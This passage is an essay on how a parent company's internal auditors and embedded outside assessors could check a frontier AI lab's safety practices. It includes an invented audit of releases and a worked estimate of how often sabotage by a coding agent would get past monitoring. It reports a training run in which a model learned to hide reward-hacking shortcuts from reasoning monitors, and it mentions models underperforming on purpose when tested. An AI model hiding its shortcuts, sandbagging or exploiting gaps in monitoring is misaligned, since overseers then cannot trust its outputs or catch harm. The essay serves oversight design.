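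- **Technical:** logs, raw test results, training settings and the weights themselves.

Auditors who see only policies and procedures can conclude that the lab designed a control well, but not that people follow it. Without technical information, they can say almost nothing about the model. They should then offer only "limited assurance" and explain what they couldn't examine.

Auditors rarely need a copy of the weights. They can run tests through a monitored connection, or work in a clean room, an isolated workspace that they can't take files out of. External reviewers have already used similar restricted access. Apollo Research examined the internal reasoning of OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models under limits on time and volume. METR used written answers, interviews and a checklist to review Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models, and judged where the evidence was strong or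 limited.

Gomez and colleagues also suggest that a company could show the most sensitive material to the chief audit executive alone. That would protect the material well, but a chief audit executive who has worked mainly in finance might not understand it.

### One audit from start to finish

Suppose a technology group has an AI lab with a rule like Google DeepMind's. Once a model reaches a critical level of capability, reviewers must accept its safety case before the lab releases it or puts it to high-risk use internally. The group's auditors want to know whether the lab followed this rule over the past year.

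The auditors first settle the criterion, the exact rule they will use to judge the lab's conduct. This takes some care because frameworks change. Google published versions of its framework in May 2024, February 2025 and September 2025, according to its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), and version 3.1 followed in April 2026. An auditor of Google DeepMind would have to judge a January 2026 release by the September 2025 version and a June 2026 release by version 3.1. In the invented lab, the auditors and managers also agree in advance that an approval counts only if it was for the same model and safety case that the lab released.

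Next the auditors need a complete list of releases and large internal uses. The lab's managers list six major releases and three internal uses. The auditors compare this list with public announcements, records of which models customers could reach, and the internal tools that used the most computing time. They find a fourth internal use, a coding agent built on an unreleased model, which had been automating part of the lab's research since August. It was missing from the list because nobody had thought of it as a deployment.

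An audit would have to cover internal uses of AI because they may have weaker protection than public ones. In *'We can't trust them completely'*, Gioino (2026) reports a warning by the researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning that labs have often not deployed safeguards for the models they use internally.

For each of the ten items, the auditors request every draft of the safety case, the test results behind it, the reviewers' comments and minutes, the approval, and the system log that shows when people first got access. If staff decided that a model didn't need a safety case, the auditors ask for the evidence behind that decision.

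An auditor at a real lab could have a great deal to read. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has separate assessments of weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control, and sections on safeguards and outside testing. An auditor could request the records behind each of these, perhaps starting with the section on key assumptions in the loss-of-control assessment, since its conclusions depend on them.

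The auditors then compare the dates for the six releases.

| Release | Final safety case | Reviewers' approval | First outside access |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | January 12 | January 20 | January 27 |
| B | March 3 | March 9 | March 16 |
| C | None | None | May 5 |
| D | July 6 | July 10 | July 8 |
| E | September 28 | September 24 | October 1 |
| F | November 2 | November 9 | November 16 |

Releases A, B and F are in order. The lab released D two days before the reviewers approved it. The reviewers approved a draft for E, but staff changed it four days later and nobody sent the new version back for review. Staff wrote no safety case for C because they judged it to be below the critical level, so the auditors have to check that judgment. The three internal uses on the managers' list were approved in time. The coding agent had no approval, and nobody had considered whether it needed one.

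An outsider couldn't make this comparison from public dates. Google announced Argon on September 30 as "rolling out soon" and published its safety post, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), on October 13. Neither date shows when the internal reviewers finished. In April 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro was available without a model card, the document describing a model's tests and limits. Google said it had tested the model before release. Both statements could be true, and an auditor with the dated test records could quickly check Google's.

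The auditors also interview people who disagreed with the decisions. They look for them in the comments on draft safety cases and among staff who left or changed teams during the year, and they speak to each one without a manager present. One reviewer tells them she asked for another week to examine D and then learned of its release from a company-wide email. To check her account, the auditors search the review system and find her request, dated July 7.

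Some people never write down their objections. Schuett suggests that internal audit could also serve as a contact point for whistleblowers, which would let these people reach the auditors without waiting for an interview.

For release C, the auditors bring in outside specialists to rerun the lab's hacking test. The lab had recorded that the model solved 11 of 50 tasks, below its alert threshold of 15. When the specialists repeat the test in the same way on the same version of the model, it solves 12, which is close enough to suggest that the lab recorded its result honestly. Then they give the model better tools and ten attempts at each task, as a determined attacker might, and it solves 21.

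So the lab's test was too weak. The new result means that the lab should have examined C much more closely before releasing it, though it doesn't prove that C had reached the critical level. A rerun can also understate what a model can do, because the model might recognize that it is in a test and deliberately do badly both times. Google's Argon report has a section on this possibility in its weapons tests. Auditors could check whether a lab had looked for such behavior, but they would need specialists to judge how well it had looked.

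The auditors write up the finding on D by stating the rule, what happened, why it happened and why it matters. The managers blame a rushed product launch and offer to send everyone a reminder, but the auditors discover that the release system never checks for an approval, so any manager in a hurry could do the same thing.

The managers agree to a better fix, in which the release system will block any model that lacks an approval for that exact model and safety case. The head of release engineering has until the end of March to build this, and the auditors will then test it by trying to release a harmless model without approval. The lab also has to reassess C and the coding agent immediately, since both are still in use.

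The report to the parent's directors can fit on one page. Three of the six releases followed the rule. One went out before approval, one went out with a safety case that the reviewers hadn't seen in its final form, and one had no safety case because of a weak test. The lab also started one large internal use without any review. The auditors conclude that the control isn't effective, but they reran only one test and have no opinion on whether any of the models is safe. Directors should probably ask first whether customers can still use C.

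If all ten items had passed, the directors would have known that the lab followed its rule, but not that the models were safe, because the reviewers could have approved ten bad safety cases on time.

### The limits of sampling

The auditors examined all six releases because there were so few. If they had picked three at random and the lab had broken the rule only once, they would have had an even chance of missing the breach. At its autumn 2026 pace, Google would make perhaps two or three dozen releases a year, which is still few enough to check every one.

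Auditors can't check everything when a lab makes, say, 2,000 changes a year to its training code. Suppose they pick 25 changes at random and find that someone approved each of them properly. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance that all 25 pass is (1 − *p*)^25. The highest failure rate that still leaves a 5% chance of a clean sample is

1 − 0.05^(1/25) ≈ 11.3%.

The auditors can be 95% confident that the failure rate is no higher than about 11%, but a rate that high would still mean more than 200 unapproved changes. If one change in 20 lacked approval, they would find no failures in their sample about 28% of the time. To lower the upper bound to 1%, they would need to test about 300 changes and find no failures.

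Checking all six of last year's releases still leaves uncertainty about next year. If the auditors treat the six as a sample of how the lab generally behaves, six passes give a 95% upper confidence bound of 1 − 0.05^(1/6), or about 39%, on the rate at which the lab breaks its rule. They can report that the lab followed its rule every time last year, but six passes alone give them little basis for promising that it will do so again. A release system that blocks unapproved models would be better evidence of future compliance.

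### The Gemini training error

Technology auditors already know a lot about change control, the rules for who may change a system and who must check the change. In October 2026, Google described a training error that shows why an AI lab needs it. Dragan and Popa explained that one training run included a penalty for taking shortcuts, which Google had accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning.

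Developers read this reasoning partly to catch models cheating. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), which Dragan coauthored, calls this a "new and fragile opportunity" for AI safety. If developers penalize a model during training for writing about a shortcut, it may learn to keep taking shortcuts without mentioning them.

*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes figures from Google's safety report. Terms related to cheating became 61% less frequent during the run, while signs of cheating in the model's solutions increased by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took silently rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who monitored only the reasoning would have thought the problem was getting better.

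The run was small, and Google says it was not part of any production model, so the figures aren't evidence that the error taught a public Gemini model to hide its shortcuts. Google deserves some credit for publishing them.

An auditor would begin with the change record for the code that applied the penalty. It should show who wrote the change, who else approved it, and what they tested. The most useful evidence would be a test, run before training started, that confirmed which parts of the model's output the penalty could affect. If the lab had no such test, that would be the main finding, even if two people had approved the change. Both could easily have overlooked a setting that exposed the model's reasoning to the penalty.

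Next the auditor would check the incident record for who noticed the error, when, and whether they searched for the same mistake elsewhere. Google's statement about production models covers this run, so to support a broader conclusion the auditor would need the settings for every production run that used the same code. The auditor should also check whether the people who approved Argon knew about the error beforehand.

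A random sample would almost certainly miss a problem like this. If one of 2,000 changes is bad, a sample of 25 has a 1.25% chance of including it. The auditor should instead ask the lab which code can reward or penalize a model, and examine every change to that code. The lab could also run an automatic check that stops training if a penalty can apply to the model's reasoning when it shouldn't.

### What a technology auditor could do now

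A parent company can start auditing AI safety before its auditors become AI specialists. In July 2026, Google advertised for someone with experience of programming, databases and internal controls, and that person could probably do everything in the middle column of the table below.

| Question | Technology auditor alone | With co-sourced specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Did reviewers approve the model before release? | Compare dates and versions, and read the minutes | Judge whether the safety case is convincing |
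| Did the lab run the tests it promised? | Match the results to the test plan and training logs | Rerun tests and judge whether they were hard enough |
| Could someone steal or misuse an unreleased model? | Check access lists, former employees' accounts and logs | Attack the system as a skilled thief would |
| Do the safeguards work? | Trace alerts to see whether anyone acted on them | Try to get around the safeguards |
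| Could a harmful training change slip through? | Check approvals and test records | Read the code and judge how it might affect the model |

The specialists' work will take longer to arrange, because the group has to find people who didn't do the original tests, agree on a contract and set up secure access. The chief audit executive should start well before the first audit. Otherwise the auditors may find a suspicious test result, as they did with release C, and have nobody who can rerun the test while the model is still in use.

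## Whether to rely on the parent's auditors

In 2024, Schuett argued that frontier AI developers should set up internal audit functions, since none seemed to have one. Going by public information, they also seemed to lack board risk committees and chief risk officers. Schuett cautioned that developers might have such structures but not publish them, or call them something else. The article covers only a function that a lab builds for itself, not whether a parent company's auditors could already be doing the job, so its argument needs some adjusting for a lab like Google DeepMind, which has a parent company.

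### What Schuett expects from internal audit

Schuett expects internal auditors to find weak risk management, give directors a more accurate picture of the risks, and offer whistleblowers someone to contact. Finding weak risk management would include checking the lab's model tests. These can mislead because the lab might not test for some dangerous ability, the tests might poorly predict how the model behaves in real use, or a sufficiently capable model might deceive the testers.

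Auditors could examine how the lab chose its tests and ask an industry body which tests other developers run. They could also sit in on discussions of the results and challenge optimistic readings. They could use early results to predict later ones, to find out how far the results generalise.

Schuett also wants auditors to check whether a lab follows its own safety framework. Several frameworks commit the developer to pause if its safeguards are too weak for what a model can do. A pause would be extremely expensive, so the people who judge the safeguards have a strong incentive to decide that they are good enough.

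The evidence for these benefits comes from other industries. Schuett cites studies that associate internal audit with stronger controls, better fraud prevention and better financial performance. But well-run companies may be more likely to have good auditors in the first place, and an audit function that prevents fraud might do little about a dangerous model. Schuett hopes researchers will study the question directly once a developer has set up an internal audit function.

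The article also gives three limits, and having a parent changes each of them somewhat.

Internal audit adds friction. OpenAI spent six months on safety research and testing before releasing GPT-4 in 2023, and Schuett thinks auditors might have found flaws in that work and delayed the release by weeks or months more. Such a delay can be in the company's interest. Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value after its Bard chatbot made mistakes in a public demonstration. The parent's auditors would probably cause more friction than the lab's own, because the lab would have to explain more to them.

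Senior managers can also capture internal audit by finding informal ways to influence what the auditors examine and report. Schuett therefore regards external assessors as an important complement. A lab's managers would find the parent's auditors harder to capture, but the parent's own executives would not.

A last limit is that the benefits depend on the people doing the work, and few candidates know both AI and auditing. A company can teach auditors about AI, as Alphabet and Microsoft could do with the auditors they already have, or it can teach AI specialists to audit. Schuett recommends some of each.

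### The case for the parent's auditors

The lab doesn't control the pay or promotion of the parent's auditors. If a finding would delay a Gemini release, the lab's head can complain about the auditor but can't dismiss them. At Danske Bank, the group's auditors, rather than the local ones in Estonia, documented the failures in 2014.

However, the parent's auditors and the lab may answer to the same executives. The head of Google DeepMind reports to Sundar Pichai, and Alphabet's internal auditors address their reports to management. The auditors can be fully independent of the lab and still depend on executives who want its models released on time.

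Another advantage is that a lab can't turn the parent's auditors away. An outside assessor gets only the access in its contract, and the lab can refuse requests for more. If the lab doesn't provide files that an internal auditor requests, the auditor can take the matter to the directors. The lab's managers can still stall, but obstructing an audit is riskier for them than declining an outsider's request.

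The parent also has audit staff and methods in place. A lab starting from nothing would need to recruit a chief audit executive, agree on a charter and train a team, which could easily take a year. This head start helps with release approvals and access controls, but much less with tests of the models themselves. Schuett points out that there is no established method for internal audits of frontier AI, and that any new one could go out of date quickly.

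Finally, the parent's auditors report to directors who control the lab's funding. Suppose the auditors find that a lab has too few people to test its models properly. The directors of DeepMind Technologies Limited probably couldn't do much about that, but Alphabet's board could pay for more testers or insist that releases wait, provided it was told about the problem.

### The case against them

The parent makes money from the release too. In July 2026, Google advertised for an auditor who would receive shares on top of a salary. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets out the rule that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate. Alphabet's own auditors would presumably not meet this requirement.

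One model release will hardly change the value of an auditor's shares. A large group also has more to lose from a disaster than a standalone lab does, because customers might abandon its other products too. The parent's auditors therefore have good reason to worry about harm that would also hurt the group, but less reason to worry about harm that nobody could trace to the group or that would fall on the public long after the group had earned its profit.

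The AI lab is also one of many items in the audit plan. This problem is serious but the easiest to fix, because the board can order an audit of the lab every year, regardless of its risk ranking.

Internal audit reports stay private, so outsiders can't judge how good the work was or even whether it took place. Schuett mentions a related worry from research on external audit, that a company's reputation may gain more from the appearance of an audit than from its substance. Privacy makes this worse because the company can take credit for work that outsiders can't inspect.

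Privacy has some advantages, however. Staff may tell an internal auditor things they wouldn't want to read in the news, and publishing a frank report on security would help thieves. The company could keep the report private but publish its date, scope and overall conclusion. If a company won't disclose that much, outsiders shouldn't give it credit for the audit.

The hardest case is a decision by the parent's own executives. Suppose a lab's reviewers want to hold back a model, the group's chief executive overrules them, and the lab releases it. The group's auditors can find out what the reviewers advised, what the chief executive read, and whether the rules allowed the override. But they are badly placed to argue that the decision was wrong, especially if the chief executive has any say in their careers.

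The auditors can supply the facts and leave the board to judge the chief executive if the board is independent enough to do so. Microsoft's and Alphabet's boards may not be, because Microsoft's chief executive also chairs its board, and Alphabet's founders have enough votes to replace directors who disagree with them.

How far to rely on the parent's auditors depends on where the pressure to cut corners comes from. If a lab is breaking rules that the parent wants it to follow, the parent's auditors are probably the best people to find out. If the parent is pushing the lab to hurry, its auditors are much less useful. Google was struggling to keep up with its rivals in August 2026, so pressure from the parent is at least plausible there.

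### A safety team in group audit, or auditors at the lab

The simplest remedy is to create a team within group internal audit that works only on AI safety. Its members would keep group audit's authority and access to the directors, and they would have time to learn how the lab works. The team needn't be large. Six people paid at the top of the salary range in Google's advertisement would cost about $1.1 million a year before bonuses and shares. AI specialists cost far more, but even ten times that amount would be a small expense for Alphabet.

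Recruiting a specialist team would be harder than paying for it, since candidates from the lab would need a cooling-off period. The team also wouldn't make the reports less secret or address decisions by the group's executives.

Alternatively, the AI unit could have its own audit function that reports separately to directors, which is closest to what Schuett proposed. No other part of the business would compete for these auditors' time. At a division like Microsoft AI, though, the head of audit would have to report to a committee of the parent's board.

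At Alphabet, an audit function dedicated to the AI lab could report to the Risk and Compliance Committee, giving that committee the formal link to internal audit that it lacks. But the function's auditors could grow too close to the lab's managers, as happened in Estonia, while the group's auditors stop checking the lab because they believe someone else is doing so.

If the lab is a division of the parent, a team within group audit seems better, because both arrangements ultimately report to the parent's board and the group's team would be harder for the lab to capture. A separate audit function makes more sense if the lab is a subsidiary whose independent directors can stop a release. Neither would help much if the parent's executives were the problem, in which case the company needs outsiders.

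### What outside assessors can see and publish

In the autumn of 2026, two AI developers without a corporate parent began letting outside assessors work on their premises. On October 15, Anthropic announced that it had started giving "employee-like access" to a team from the nonprofit METR. The team's six members work with company equipment and can use internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes but can require redactions. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators.

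OpenAI followed on November 16 with four assessors, which it announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The terms differ a good deal.

| Assessor | What it examines | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks from Anthropic's models | Similar to an employee's | METR publishes; Anthropic can redact non-public information |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to undermine human control | Six staff for four months; selected models, training data and monitoring systems | Two reports; OpenAI can request redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavorable |
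| Transluce at OpenAI | Whether OpenAI's own tests catch deception and similar behavior | Six weeks; a handful of models, selected tests and safety case documents | One report; OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models |
| METR at OpenAI | Bad behavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) | Versions of the model from that run, with test and monitoring records | Under OpenAI's general protocol, which includes disclosure periods |
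| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Model internals | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings made public |

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes many of OpenAI's terms and says Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work. That seems fair, because helping to debug a training run is useful but closer to second-line support than to assurance.

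METR's first major report under the Anthropic arrangement shows how much redaction can matter. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR had the right to disclose these redactions, and it listed the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

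METR acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence was also open to more than one interpretation, so readers know what METR concluded but can't check whether they would have interpreted the evidence the same way. They still learn much more than they would from a private internal audit.

OpenAI's terms are more restrictive. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September, but critics say the program falls well short of that, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the four assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages and only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive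 conversation. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

These rules would make it hard to hear from a worried engineer. A parent's internal auditors could interview the engineer alone and, with the right authority, read the messages. OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. It also said it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

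Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* discloses the conditions of the pilot. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant requests for further access, but Transluce will report publicly what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. OpenAI covers practical costs such as computing but does not otherwise pay Transluce. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives Transluce's complete findings, and Transluce can take disputes directly to that committee.

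A corporate group could copy that last arrangement. If an outside assessor sent its full report to a committee of the parent's board, no executive could soften it before the committee read it. The committee could also compare it with the internal auditors' reports.

Wanting to be invited back can also make an assessor less independent. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include time for the company to fix problems before the findings are published. This delay is reasonable for a security flaw that attackers could exploit, but it would mostly protect the company if the finding were that it had ignored its reviewers.

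The pilots at OpenAI are also short. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow their six-week pilot with a more complete assessment in early 2027. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessment, with detailed public reports at least every quarter and clear ways to escalate a problem. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such programs "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings carry little weight in the company's decisions. Internal audit may also achieve little under these conditions.

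### Whether Google and Microsoft have anything similar

Google has given outside assessors temporary access. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot assessment of the risks of AI agents used inside AI companies. Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models at the time. The assessment window was one month, so the pilot was closer to a visit than to METR's later arrangement at Anthropic.

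In late September 2026, Google also signed a voluntary accord with President Trump, along with five other companies, on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that by December the companies had agreed to hire external safety auditors by the end of that month and had set dates in January for control standards and board reviews. It is not yet clear whether Google's auditors will get access like METR's at Anthropic.

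The accord could also affect Alphabet's internal auditors. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* says the accord's four layers of oversight include internal and external audits. For Google, Alphabet's existing audit function would be the obvious choice for the internal audits. But if "internal audit" is used in its loose sense here, a review team inside the lab might be enough, without the parent's auditors. Shareholders could ask Alphabet which arrangement it intends.

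Microsoft was not one of the six signatories and did not take part in METR's pilot. It may still have outside assessors, and its framework provides for outside experts to run or review some tests. A commitment to give a named assessor continuing access and the right to publish would go much further than that provision.

### Levels of assurance

Outside assessments vary so much that a reader learns very little from the phrase "an independent audit". *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence an audit justifies.

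At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can mainly assess the properties of a particular system. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1, which corresponds to the best practice of early 2026, as a baseline for frontier AI in general, and propose AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. AAL-2 requires auditors to have more access to non-public information, rely less on the company's statements, and examine risks across the whole company.

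At the higher levels, auditors take even less for granted, and at AAL-4 they could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything important. Brundage and colleagues don't think AAL-3 or AAL-4 is feasible yet, for technical and organisational reasons, and call for research and trials to change that.

By these descriptions, Transluce's six-week pilot looks closer to AAL-1, because it examines a few models and selected tests, and OpenAI decides what else Transluce may see. METR's work at Anthropic seems closer to AAL-2, at least in its access, although its report covers one subject rather than the whole company. These are rough judgments, and the assessors might place their work differently.

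The levels are for third parties, so a parent's internal auditors can't claim one. But the question behind the levels, how much of the conclusion depends on taking the lab's word, is worth asking of an internal audit too. Internal auditors who find an AI system that managers left off their list, as in the invented audit of the lab's releases, are no longer taking the lab's word for which systems exist. With full access to company records, they might detect deception by the lab more easily than an outsider could, but they could never rule out deception by the parent, because they are part of the parent company.

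Brundage and colleagues also propose safeguards for the auditors' independence. Auditors would disclose their financial ties and observe cooling-off periods when moving to or from the industry. Standard terms would make it harder for a company to shop around for a lenient auditor. Because models change fast, auditors would state the assumptions behind each finding, and the finding would lapse automatically if those assumptions stopped being true. A parent's internal auditors could adopt that last idea immediately.

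The paper's long list of contributors includes staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which could all gain work if companies took its advice. That is a reason to want evidence from the first few years of such audits, though it doesn't make the advice wrong. The paper recommends independent checks on the quality of auditors, including an oversight body modelled on the PCAOB.

### How the two could divide the work

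Suppose the invented lab that began using its coding agent without a review now writes a safety case for it. The agent is an unreleased model that changes the lab's training code. The managers argue that it is safe because monitoring software reads everything it does and staff would stop any attempt at sabotage.

To test the software, the external assessor's specialists make the agent attempt sabotage 100 times in a sealed copy of the lab's systems. The software flags 92 of the attempts. If the assessor stopped there, the directors might conclude that about 8% of attempts would get past the software.

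Group internal audit examines how the lab uses the software. The auditors compare the agent's activity logs with the monitoring records and find that the software covers only 90% of the agent's work, because one team turned it off to save computing time. They also find that staff review only 75% of the alerts before the agent's changes take effect and leave the rest until someone has time.

Combining the results gives a very different picture. Of 1,000 attempts at sabotage, the software would see 900 and flag 828, and staff would stop 621 in time:

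1,000 × 0.90 × 0.92 × 0.75 = 621.

So about 38% of sabotage attempts would succeed, nearly five times the rate that the assessor's test suggests. This assumes that the agent attempts sabotage equally often everywhere. If it learned which team had turned the software off, it could do all its damage there.

The assessor would probably have missed the team that had no monitoring, unless an employee mentioned it, and the terms of access might have prevented that. The internal auditors would have missed the 8% of monitored attempts that the software doesn't flag, because they couldn't have designed convincing sabotage. To get the combined figure, the assessor and the auditors have to agree in advance who measures what, and the chief audit executive has to check the assessor's work before relying on it.

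The fixes require relatively few resources. If the lab turned the software on everywhere and held back the agent's changes until someone had reviewed the alerts, the success rate would fall to about 8%. Management is responsible for deciding whether 8% is acceptable, and the board for challenging that decision.

Even together, the assessor and the auditors would miss a kind of sabotage that nobody had thought to test for, or an agent that behaved differently because it recognised the test. If the group's chief executive kept the agent running at a 38% success rate because a competitor was ahead, the auditors could tell the board but not the public. The assessor could warn the public only if its contract allowed it to. Under terms like Transluce's, it couldn't publish its results, because the agent is an internal-only model.
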